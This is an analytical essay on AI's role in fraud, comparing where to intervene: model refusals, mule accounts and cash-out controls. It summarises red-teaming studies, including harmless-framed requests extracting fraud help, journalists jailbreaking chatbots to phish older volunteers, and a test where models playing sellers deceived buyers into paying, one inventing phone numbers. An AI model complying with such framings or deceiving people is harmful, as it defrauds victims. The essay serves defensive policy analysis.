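Translation is the clearest case of AI supplying a skill that offenders were short of. The dating network's supervisors and staff did not share a language, and the fake lawyers needed to sound American. Human interpreters could have done this work, but the offenders would have had to pay and trust them.

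Good writing seems to matter less than reaching the right people. OpenAI judged that the method of distribution significantly affected a scam's success, however much AI the scammers used. In the dating fraud, targeted adverts appeared to be a key driver of engagement. The scammers wrote the adverts with ChatGPT but still had to pay a social media platform to show them.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with a victim before steering them towards a fake investment. Scam compounds depend on trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations. Most of their work is making contact and building trust, which the researchers consider particularly easy to automate, and the accounts they gathered included concrete examples of language models in use. The researchers also compared a model with human operators in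 scam-style conversations. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

Models can also persuade people to give money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers, and its effect on real donations to charity was a little over three times as large. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers expected to encourage giving, including emotional activation and anticipated regret.

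These experiments are strong evidence that a fraud doesn't need a talented human talker. But the participants were already in the conversation, so the AI did not have to find them or get a message past a spam filter, and nobody had to launder the proceeds. Giving to a charity is also easier to justify than sending money to a stranger. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what offenders adopt, because older methods may be cheaper and already fit the way offenders run their business.

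Practice so far partly supports them. The Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 was using AI-generated adverts to recruit human "chatters". If AI had already removed the need for labour, the network would have had little reason to recruit them. Perhaps coerced workers are still cheaper than building a reliable automated system, or perhaps the change has only begun. If the change goes further, the number of conversations a gang can hold will no longer limit the size of the fraud, and other limits, such as access to victims and bank accounts, will matter more.

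### The evidence at each step

The forum study and the AI companies report little about two steps at the start of the script, finding victims and contacting them. *The AI Scam Boom*, by F-Secure, a security company that sells protection against such scams, reports some cases in which offenders used AI to search scraped social media data for likely victims. It found limited evidence that they used AI to place calls or send text messages directly.

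The table applies this to the ten steps of the payment request. "Well documented" means that several sources describe offenders using AI for that kind of task, mostly in romance and investment fraud. For the last two steps, "None found" is weak evidence that offenders don't use AI, because money laundering is hard to observe through AI companies or open forums.

| Step | AI use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
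| 1. Choose a target | Thinly documented | Some target lists built from social media data, according to F-Secure |
| 2. Study it | Thinly documented | One case of profiling victims from stolen data, listed by Anthropic |
| 3. Get a sending account | Thinly documented | Forum discussion of fake images for passing identity checks on social media |
| 4. Get a receiving account | Thinly documented, and indirect | A synthetic identity service might help open an account; no case of recruiting money mules |
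| 5. Write the request | Well documented | Drafting and translation in OpenAI's cases and on forums |
| 6. Deliver it | Thinly documented | AI wrote adverts and ran bots, but there is little evidence of it contacting victims directly |
| 7. Answer questions | Well documented | Live conversations in romance and investment fraud, some of them partly automated |
| 8. Obtain the payment | Well documented for the pressure, none found for the transfer | Messages demanding fees and deposits |
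| 9. Move the money | None found | Scammers used AI to analyse their accounts, not to move funds |
| 10. Cash out | None found | Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services at this step |

The evidence that offenders use AI for steps 1 and 2 is thin, which matters most for the small association. Cisco Talos's argument that AI makes such targets worth attacking depends on AI making them less work to research, and that is still largely an inference. There is much stronger evidence that offenders use AI to write the email and keep up the conversation, which would help an offender who had found the treasurer by other means.

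## Comparing places to intervene

The steps where offenders clearly use AI are not necessarily the best ones to block, because an offender who loses one writing tool may find another in minutes. To compare steps, an analyst has to know what the offender would do if each one were blocked. The most useful attempt to work this out for an online trade concerned spam email and was made long before language models could write it.

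### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced what the shops advertised in spam emails depended on, from the link in the email to the parcel in the post. In one case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent an email advertising an online pharmacy. The domain name came from a Russian registrar (a company that sells such names), and the pharmacy's computers were in China, Brazil and Turkey. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

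The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped those with similar pages. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They found that only 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes, were behind 69,002 domains selling these goods. A programme typically runs the shop, takes the money, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission of 30–50%.

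The researchers could not tell from the websites which banks received the money, so they attempted 120 purchases. They used a separate prepaid Visa card for each, so that the card issuer's records would identify the bank that received the payment. The banks authorised 76 of the purchases. Of these, 56 settled, and the goods arrived for 49.

The 76 payments involved just 13 banks. When the researchers weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. They had not bought from every site, so for this figure they assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank. Their repeat purchases supported the assumption, with two exceptions.

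Concentration alone would have been a poor guide to where to intervene. A single registrar had supplied almost 40% of the domains, but a shop that lost its domain could buy another elsewhere for less than a dollar. The researchers therefore also looked at what each resource would cost to replace. The prices below are from around 2010.

| Resource | Alternatives | What replacing it took |
|---|---|---|
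| Hijacked computers | Millions | About $200 per thousand in Western countries, $5–10 per thousand in Asia |
| Rented hosting that ignores complaints | Plentiful | From about $30 a month |
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Set-up fees, at least five days, and deposits that the shop could lose |

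The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes still used the same bank. Most of those that had moved went to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. This suggests that willing banks were scarce, but it doesn't show how hard the programmes would have looked for new banks if all three main banks had dropped them at once. *Priceless*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined what happened when card networks and brand owners did get accounts closed.

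### A rule for choosing

Levchenko and colleagues proposed judging a measure by two things: the defender's overhead in carrying it out, and its impact on the offender's business. They defined the impact as

business impact = replacement cost + revenue lost while the resource is being replaced.

The second term can easily be larger. Suppose a shop takes $1,000 a day. If it loses a $1 domain and replaces it within an hour, the impact is about $43. If it loses its bank account for five days, the impact is $5,000 plus any fees or lost deposits. The researchers could not measure all these quantities precisely for real shops, so they relied on the differences being too large for more precise figures to change the order.

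The criterion should also include the disruption to legitimate users. For example, the researchers proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks the researchers had identified. The spam shops had mostly declared their line of business correctly, with 85% of the pharmacy purchases coded as coming from drug stores, so the refusals could have been targeted fairly well. They would still have blocked such payments to any honest pharmacy that used the same bank.

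An intervention also needs someone who can carry it out. In the spam case, the researchers expected that persuading the shops' banks to act would take longer than opening a new account elsewhere, and it was unclear whether the sales were illegal in those banks' countries. American card issuers were better placed because they could identify a shop's new bank with a few test purchases and add it to a blocklist faster than the shop could find another. They had already stopped settling some online gambling payments, so the idea was feasible, although the researchers expected serious political difficulties.

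The best step to target is therefore the one where a measure would prevent the most harm after offenders have found replacements, provided that the burden on the defender and honest users is acceptable and somebody has both the information and the power to act.

The rule also applies to the false payment request, but the conclusion about banks may not. A spam shop needs an account that can accept card payments for weeks or months, whereas the person posing as the association's chair needs one that can receive a single transfer and pass it on before anyone freezes it. That account could be at almost any bank, so the scarce resource, if there is one, is more likely to be the money mule than the bank.

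### If every step matters equally

Some invented numbers help to show what the rule depends on. Suppose a group sends false payment requests to 10,000 treasurers in a month.

| Step | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders contact treasurers | – | 10,000 |
| The message reaches the treasurer | 50% | 5,000 |
| The treasurer agrees to pay | 2% | 100 |
| The association's bank lets the payment through | 80% | 80 |
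| The offenders cash it out | 75% | 60 |

At £2,000 each, the 60 payments bring in £120,000. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real fraud.

Because the total is a product, halving any one rate halves the take to £60,000. On these numbers no step is special, and a measure's value depends on two things: the share of cases it stops, *s*, and the share of those that offenders then get through by another route, *r*. The take that remains is

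£120,000 × [1 − *s*(1 − *r*)].

If a refusal policy stops half of the contacts, but 90% of the stopped attempts go ahead with another model, the policy prevents only 5% of the contacts and the offenders' takings fall to £114,000. If a control on cash-out also stops half of the cases, but offenders reroute 30% of the stopped cases, it prevents 35% and the takings fall to £78,000.

Making refusals stricter would hardly help in this example. Even if the first model refused every request connected with the fraud, the offenders would move 90% of their blocked attempts to another model and still get £108,000. Reducing that percentage would help much more. If the two substitution rates were reversed, so that offenders moved 30% of blocked attempts to another model and found another route for 90% of blocked cash-outs, refusals would be the better measure by the same margin.

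The argument for acting at cash-out depends on offenders being able to replace an AI model more easily than a bank account. That seems likely when they need only a short, polite email, which many models can write, including open-weight ones. It is less certain when they need a tool that researches thousands of associations and answers their questions. Forum members complain that ways round safeguards usually stop working within days, which also suggests that switching takes some effort.

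The formula assumes that a replacement is as good as the original, which overstates the offender's prospects. Suppose the other model writes slightly worse emails and persuades 1.8% of the treasurers who receive them instead of 2%. The refusal policy then leaves about £108,600 instead of £114,000, so a small loss of quality nearly doubles the policy's effect.

The original refusal policy and the cash-out control would together leave £74,100 in losses if each worked as well as it did alone. But the refusal policy saves £6,000 by itself and only £3,900 when added to the cash-out control, because some of the payments it prevents would have failed anyway.

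Counting the costs to honest users can reverse the ranking. The cash-out control keeps £42,000 from the offenders. If it also delayed 20,000 honest payments, at a cost of £3 each, it would cost honest users £60,000. A control that picked out suspicious accounts more accurately might keep more from offenders than it cost honest users, but one that delayed every transfer would not.

### If mule accounts run short

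Multiplying the rates assumes that ten times as many messages will bring in ten times as much money. That assumption fails if the offenders run out of something they need, such as accounts to receive the money.

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2016) argued from American banking around 2010 that money mules were probably a major bottleneck in fraud with stolen bank passwords. A thief who gets into an account can send money to another American account, but the bank can reverse that transfer once the victim complains. A mule accepts the reversible payment and forwards most of it in an irreversible form, such as a wire transfer abroad.

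On their account, thieves can't do this themselves because American banks have to refund consumers for unauthorised transfers. If customers could send money irreversibly and untraceably from home, a dishonest one could send their savings to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to make such transfers difficult for everybody, usually by requiring the sender to appear in person or confirm the transfer by phone.

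Mules also appear to be in short supply. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) mentions one botnet that collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer. Using every password from that botnet would therefore have taken around 300,000 mules a year. The paper also quotes a Cisco estimate that stolen credentials could outnumber available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.

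Their evidence from prices is weaker. Sellers offered stolen credentials for 5% or less of the money in the account, which the researchers took as a sign that emptying the account was the difficult part. But in earlier work they had explained the low prices differently, saying that sellers cheated so often that buyers would not pay much. Both explanations may be true. They also name banks' own fraud detection as a possible bottleneck.

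The shortage has a striking consequence. If thieves already have far more passwords than they can use, a small reduction in password theft will not reduce fraud at all. The same can happen with false payment requests. Suppose the group's mule accounts can cash out at most 40 payments a month. The take is then

£2,000 × the smaller of (0.006 × contacts) and (mule capacity),

where 0.006 is the product of the four rates in the earlier example.

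| Contacts a month | Payments the group could otherwise cash out | Mule capacity | Take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 40 | £80,000 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 40 | £80,000 |
| 50,000 | 300 | 40 | £80,000 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 20 | £40,000 |

With this limit, using AI to contact ten times as many treasurers does not increase the group's take, and halving those 100,000 contacts would not reduce it. Halving the number of accounts would reduce the take to £40,000, however many emails the group sends.

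In this example, blocking contacts reduces a group's income only when fewer than about 6,700 a month get through, because there are then too few to keep the mules busy. Halving the contacts of a group that sends 10,000 requests a month would reduce its take to £60,000, but a group that sends 100,000 would lose no income until more than 93% were blocked. If AI makes messages nearly free, measures against messages would therefore have to block almost all of them to affect such a group's income.

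This calculation is too favourable to cash-out controls because it gives every payment the same value. A group with 600 possible payments that could cash out only 40 would choose the largest. If those averaged £5,000, the group would collect £200,000. AI could then increase losses even if the number of accounts stayed the same, and reducing contacts would leave the group with fewer large payments to choose from. Florêncio and Herley make a similar point about stolen passwords, arguing that thieves will use only the best accounts when mules are scarce.

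Closing mule accounts might protect the smallest victims most, at least from organised groups. Krebs put the value of each mule at slightly under $10,000, so a gang with few mules would be unlikely to use one to steal £2,000 from a small association's volunteer treasurer. This also makes Cisco Talos's argument about small targets less certain, because an association is worth robbing only if the gang has an account to spare.

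Mule capacity can also grow. AI might help criminals recruit mules, and stolen identities may make it easier to open accounts at banks that do not require customers to appear in person. American banks generally did require this when Florêncio and Herley were writing. Their conclusion that hindering mule recruitment is the only effective way to reduce online fraud is too strong for other payment systems, or for fraud in which victims make the transfer themselves.

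An analyst could test which calculation is closer to the truth by looking at what happens when banks close a batch of accounts. If mules are the bottleneck, their commission should rise, and gangs should drop small payments or leave willing victims waiting. If neither happens, the gangs probably had accounts in reserve. The bottleneck could also be something other than mules. For example, the Cambodian network that was advertising for human "chatters" seems to have been short of labour.

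### Whether the victim gets the money back

Both calculations count what the offenders receive rather than what the victims lose. In the first, banks let 80 payments through, so the associations lose £160,000, even though the offenders cash out only £120,000. A control at cash-out stops a further £42,000 from reaching the offenders, but the treasurer has already paid by then, so the associations recover that money only if somebody returns it.

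The refusal policy looks better by this measure. It prevents four of the 80 payments, saving four associations £8,000 in total. The cash-out control helps that month's victims more only if they get back more than about a fifth of the money it stops.

Banks have sometimes done much better than that. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts of between $110,000 and $2 million from American organisations. Banks blocked or reversed 68% to 100% of the money in each case, or about $4 million out of $5 million in total. However, these are cases that a journalist happened to document, and the thieves made the transfers themselves. A treasurer who sent the money willingly may find it harder to recover.

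Timing also determines who bears the loss. In the researchers' example, a thief sends $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the bank reverses the original payment, the victim gets the money back and the mule owes $8,100. If the mule cannot pay, a bank has to absorb the debt. Reversing the payment after the mule has forwarded the money therefore shifts the loss to the mule or a bank and takes nothing from the thief. To keep the money from the thief, a bank has to freeze it before the mule forwards it.

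Cash-out controls can also deter later crimes, even when nobody gets a refund. Suppose the group spends £90,000 a month on staff, accounts and software. It would still profit on £114,000 but not on £78,000, so the cash-out control might close the business and spare all of the next month's victims. If it spends only £50,000, either measure would leave it in profit, and it may send more requests. The proposal to cut off spam shops' card payments relied on this deterrence, because it was meant to make the whole trade unprofitable.

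### Which steps AI makes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method for comparing the stages of a network attack. They argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI makes a slow or expensive stage fast or inexpensive. The method ranks stages by how much AI could reduce the time or money they require.

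After studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, the researchers chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They identified the stages that took the most time, money or skill, then selected tests of whether a model could do the work at those stages. The last step is to combine the results into a score for how much the model would reduce the time, money or skill an attack takes.

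To check their choice of stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and other expenses for each of the seven stages in the cyber kill chain. The researchers called a stage a "bottleneck" if it used at least 10% of the total. Weaponisation, which includes building the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine attacks, and reconnaissance was one in seven. On average, weaponisation took about 36% of the resources and reconnaissance about 19%.

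These shares limit how much automation can save. If AI did nine-tenths of the weaponisation, the average attack would cost about 32% less. Installation accounted for only about 3% of the total, so automating it completely would make little difference. Comparing stages in this way is a sensible basis for deciding which abilities to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises AI developers to look for the stages at which AI would be necessary or significantly advantageous to an attacker.

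Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" for a stage that takes a lot of work or money, whereas Levchenko and colleagues use it for a stage with few alternatives and a high switching cost. A stage can meet one definition but not the other. Writing malicious software may take months, but the attacker can then use it against many victims. A mule account may take little work to obtain, but the gang needs a new one whenever a bank freezes the old one.

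For the payment request, the two approaches would probably favour different steps. The Google DeepMind framework lists the bottlenecks in phishing as gathering information about the target, creating the malicious content and delivering it. All three come before the victim responds, and the framework's seven stages do not include cash-out. An analyst using it would therefore concentrate on the research and the email, while one following the spam researchers would continue to the receiving account.

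When AI makes a step in a crime easy, it usually makes that step easy to repeat. An offender who has used one model to research 10,000 associations can have another do it again, as long as a comparable model is available. If AI saves offenders a lot of work at one step, that may therefore be a reason to intervene somewhere else. It is a reason to control the model only if few other models could save them as much work.

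The framework paper's test results are out of date. In those tests, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges, but only one of the 12 hard ones. By November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them by unintended shortcuts. It could not complete any of 13 newer challenges that simulated whole attacks.

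Models have since completed simulated attacks from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, one of which required 32 steps. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

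These results matter a great deal for network intrusions but very little for the false payment request. If only a few hosted models can carry out a difficult intrusion, an offender who loses access to them has no equivalent substitute. Access to the model is then also a bottleneck in the spam researchers' sense, until other developers catch up. But many models can write to a treasurer in the chair's name, and could do so well before these scores began to rise.

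## Refusals and content filters in the model

Making a model refuse to write a fraudulent email to a treasurer can be worthwhile even though many other models could write a convincing one. A refusal has an advantage over every later measure in the script because it comes before the offender has contacted anyone, so if it works, no one loses money.

Refusals also cost little, because a developer trains the model once and each further refusal costs almost nothing, whereas a bank may have to investigate suspicious accounts one by one. The same training covers frauds such as romance scams, identity theft and false invoices, including those for which nobody has written a crime script. Closing mule accounts, by contrast, affects only the crimes whose proceeds pass through them.

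Refusals may also stop people who are only half committed. A professional gang will probably look for another model, but someone idly trying out a fraud may give up. A refusal is one of the few measures that could reach them before they have put any work into the crime.

### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a general way to decide when to restrict what AI can do. They describe a "Misuse Chain", in which someone obtains the capabilities they need, misuses them and causes harm, and others then respond. An intervention can modify capabilities, as refusals and content filters do, mitigate harm, as spam filters do, or respond to harm, as prosecution does. The chain is less detailed than a crime script, and it counts resources other than AI as capabilities, so a mule account belongs at the same stage as the model.

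Almost any restriction also hinders honest people, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as

trade-off = value ratio × targetedness ratio,

where

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

and

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse / average effect on a use).

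The paper's text defines the targetedness ratio as the inverse of its formula, but the formula is the version that makes sense. A result above 1 means the measure prevents more harm than it causes honest users.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000,000 honest requests for a payment email. In the earlier example, 10,000 contacts cost the associations £160,000, so assume each fraudulent request causes £16 of harm and each honest one is worth £1. The value ratio is 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. A filter catches half of the fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. Blocking fraudulent requests prevents only 10% of their harm, because 90% of fraudsters go to another model. Blocking an honest request loses half its value, because the user has to write the email unaided. The targetedness ratio is (50/1) × (0.1/0.5) = 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.16, which matches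 the £800 of fraud the filter prevents divided by the £5,000 it costs honest users.

These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the conclusion. The result rises to 1.6 if the filter wrongly blocks one honest request in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and to 1.12 if only 30% of the blocked fraudsters find another model. If a fraudster sends each reply to 100 treasurers, the harm per request is 100 times greater and the result rises to 16. Whether a filter is worthwhile depends heavily on how offenders use the answers, which the developer can't see.

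Wrongly blocked requests are a problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of one set of long tasks in independent tests, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company has since reduced such mistakes but still accepts some to keep a wider safety margin. That may be reasonable for weapons and network intrusions, but a filter that blocked a third of all payment emails would be intolerable.

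Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities: measures at other stages do not work well enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction barely affects legitimate use. They add that restrictions are often blunt because they act so far from the harm. Someone who intervenes later can see what the offender wrote and how they used it.

They apply this to spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to a particular person. A model can hardly distinguish such a message from a marketing email, and a motivated offender could retrain a model to write it anyway. They still favour some restrictions, such as offering advanced models only through a service that logs suspicious requests, so that the provider can investigate users who keep making them. But they think the most effective measures may be those that mitigate harm, such as systems that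 flag incoming mail, whether or not AI wrote it, when the sender's address resembles that of a known contact.

The false payment request fits their conditions poorly. The email provider, the treasurer and the bank can all act later, the loss is serious but limited, and honest bookkeepers write similar emails every day.

### How much help models give

The most thorough test of refusals in fraud is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its requests covered romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which the offender poses as an executive to get an employee to send money or information. Each crime had three versions, for a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with them, and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios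 were realistic.

The requests followed six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. The researchers asked an opening question and a follow-up at each stage, so each sequence had 12 requests. They wrote every sequence in two versions that asked for the same information, one that stated a criminal purpose and one that sounded legitimate. In total, they ran 1,674 sequences, or 20,088 evaluations, on 14 models.

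Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response from one to six for "actionability", or how ready it was to use in a crime. A refusal scored one, generic information two, a draft that needed more work three, and a response that was ready to use four. Tools that could carry out tasks with little human help scored five or six. A separate scale measured how far the response went beyond what an ordinary web search would find, although the researchers relied on experts' judgement for this and did not compare the responses with real searches.

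| Result | Actionability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All models: scored two or below | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models: scored four or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Models with safeguards removed: scored four or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The models therefore gave little practical help, but the 88.5% figure includes generic answers as well as refusals, so it is not a refusal rate. It also combines openly criminal requests with harmless-looking ones, and real offenders may use a different mix. A low average is less reassuring than it seems because an offender may need only one usable email.

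Harmless-looking requests raised the predicted actionability score by an average of 0.86 points and the information score by 1.20 compared with openly criminal ones. The difference was greatest for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Openly criminal requests there averaged 1.17 for actionability, close to complete refusal, while harmless-looking ones averaged 1.89. Refusals worked least well for CEO impersonation, which consists mainly of ordinary communication and was the scenario most like the payment request. Even openly criminal requests averaged 1.62 for that crime, the highest of the three.

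The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied. With harmless-looking requests, predicted scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove its safeguards. Larger and newer models did not consistently help more. The Llama model is small, so its tendency to comply evidently made up for its limited ability. The researchers did not compare each modified model with its own original, however, so the 22.5% figure does not isolate the effect of safeguards.

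Besides Sonnet 4.5, the study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o4-mini and a web-searching version of it, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and four models from Mistral, one of them with its safeguards removed. It included no models from Google or any Chinese developer. All 14 are now old. Anthropic alone has since released several stronger generations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers said fives and sixes were nearly absent because models could not yet carry out such tasks autonomously, which is no longer true.

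Newer models do not necessarily refuse more reliably. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and rarely refused benign ones. In September, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These tests cover many kinds of harm, not just fraud.

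### A newer test, with models as the fraudsters

In November 2026, the security company F-Secure tested whether models would carry out a fraud themselves. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten recent models play someone giving away garden furniture online. Each model had to get the buyer to pay a delivery fee in advance and discourage them from collecting the furniture. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions didn't use the word "scam" or try to disable any safeguards.

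The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. Each of the ten models held 120 conversations. In the table, "agreed to payment on delivery" means that the seller stayed in its role but the buyer risked no money.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
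| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 13 |

Overall, the buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. The payment rates are weak evidence of how human victims would behave, since the buyers were models playing people who wanted the furniture, and the simulation was not hidden from them. A safer model may also have played a more suspicious buyer. The refusals are more informative. Only Grok refused every time, and DeepSeek's model refused once.

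Opus dropped the demand for advance payment in most of its conversations, and in 44 it openly declined the script and wrote an honest reply instead. Refusal rates alone would still have made it look almost as unsafe as DeepSeek, so Squire recommends scoring models by what happens to the other person's money. This seems right for models that act as agents, because a model that stays in the conversation can still protect the victim.

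Models did not always stop when they recognised the scam. Squire found signs of recognition in 472 conversations, but the buyer still paid in advance in 133 of them. Sonnet, for instance, reasoned that it did intend to deliver the furniture. Squire criticises the models for considering their own honesty instead of the risk to the buyer.

Their behaviour is a little easier to defend than that suggests, because the instructions never told the model that the furniture would not arrive and even specified a delivery area. An honest seller tired of people not turning up might give a model similar instructions. Squire did not test such a seller, so Grok, despite its perfect record, might refuse honest people too. The models have less excuse for inventing identities. When guarded buyers wanted to know who they were dealing with, Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid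 every time.

In the experiment, a model graded the conversations for at most $15.39, or about 1.3 cents each if it graded all 1,200. A provider that checked every conversation this way would face a large bill, but it could limit the checks to conversations flagged by a cheaper filter.

### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Tests on models alone don't show whether people would fall for what the models write. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, which led to a page explaining the study.

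MediaPost reports that most of the chatbots refused when the intention to defraud was clear. The journalists still obtained several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. According to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters investigation, Grok produced one email with a warning that it should not be used in the real world. A year later, Grok 4.7 refused 120 times, which suggests that a developer can change this behaviour considerably, although the two tests used different tasks.

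Eight of the 91 emails written by Meta AI drew a click, as did three of Grok's 83 and one of Claude's 22. None of the 40 from DeepSeek or the 33 from ChatGPT did. These numbers can't show which chatbot writes the most effective scam emails, because only nine different emails were sent and some may have had a more tempting subject.

The study shows that emails good enough to deceive some people got past the safeguards of 2025. It does not show that AI made the emails more effective, because the volunteers did not receive comparable emails written by people. People who click on a link also do not necessarily lose money. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

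One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

### Fraud that looks like ordinary business

Better training can reduce some of these failures, but it can't supply information missing from the request, such as who will send the email and who owns the receiving account. Heiding and Lermen argue that filters that scan incoming messages have the same limitation, since a malicious message can be identical to a legitimate one.

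A model could get more information from a whole conversation than from any single question. For example, a user might ask who pays an association's bills, then how its chair writes, and then for an urgent request written in the chair's name. Mai and colleagues saw one model refuse a request, citing the sequence of requests as a sign of malicious intent, but answer the same request in another run. An offender can also divide the work between several services so that no provider sees the whole sequence.

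A provider could make its filter stricter, but that would affect far more honest people than fraudsters. In the worked example, honest requests outnumbered fraudulent ones by 1,000 to one, so even a filter that caught every fraudulent request and blocked only 1% of honest ones would block ten honest requests for each fraudulent one.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

If a model does refuse, an offender can switch to an open-weight model. Its developer may have trained it to refuse too, but anyone with the parameters can often undo that training, and the developer can't withdraw copies already released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which safeguards hardly interfered. In Squire's experiment, all six open-weight models took money from most of the less guarded buyers without being modified.

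Open-weight models are only months behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

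Nobody has measured a comparable lag for fraud, but a lag would make little difference to the payment request. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and its version without safeguards still gave the most actionable help in the AISI study. A lag matters more for difficult network intrusions, because defenders can use the delay to prepare.

Policy has so far focused on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing cyber risks covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. A similar scheme for fraud would miss the models offenders could most easily use.

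### Whether friction deters offenders

Defenders of refusals can reply that a substitute is useful only to someone who finds it and sets it up. Even a small obstacle may put off a beginner, and it slows down a busy gang. Situational prevention relies on the same reasoning, since most of its locks and barriers can be overcome.

Some evidence supports this. The AISI study found that models mostly refused openly criminal requests or gave only basic information, so an offender who asks for help with a crime is unlikely to get much. Hughes and colleagues' forum study concluded that safeguards hindered large-scale use. Offenders also appear to value mainstream models. The Cambodian scam networks used ChatGPT and risked exposure even though open-weight models were available. Switching may have been harder than it seems, or ChatGPT may have refused so little of their translation and office work that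 they had no reason to switch.

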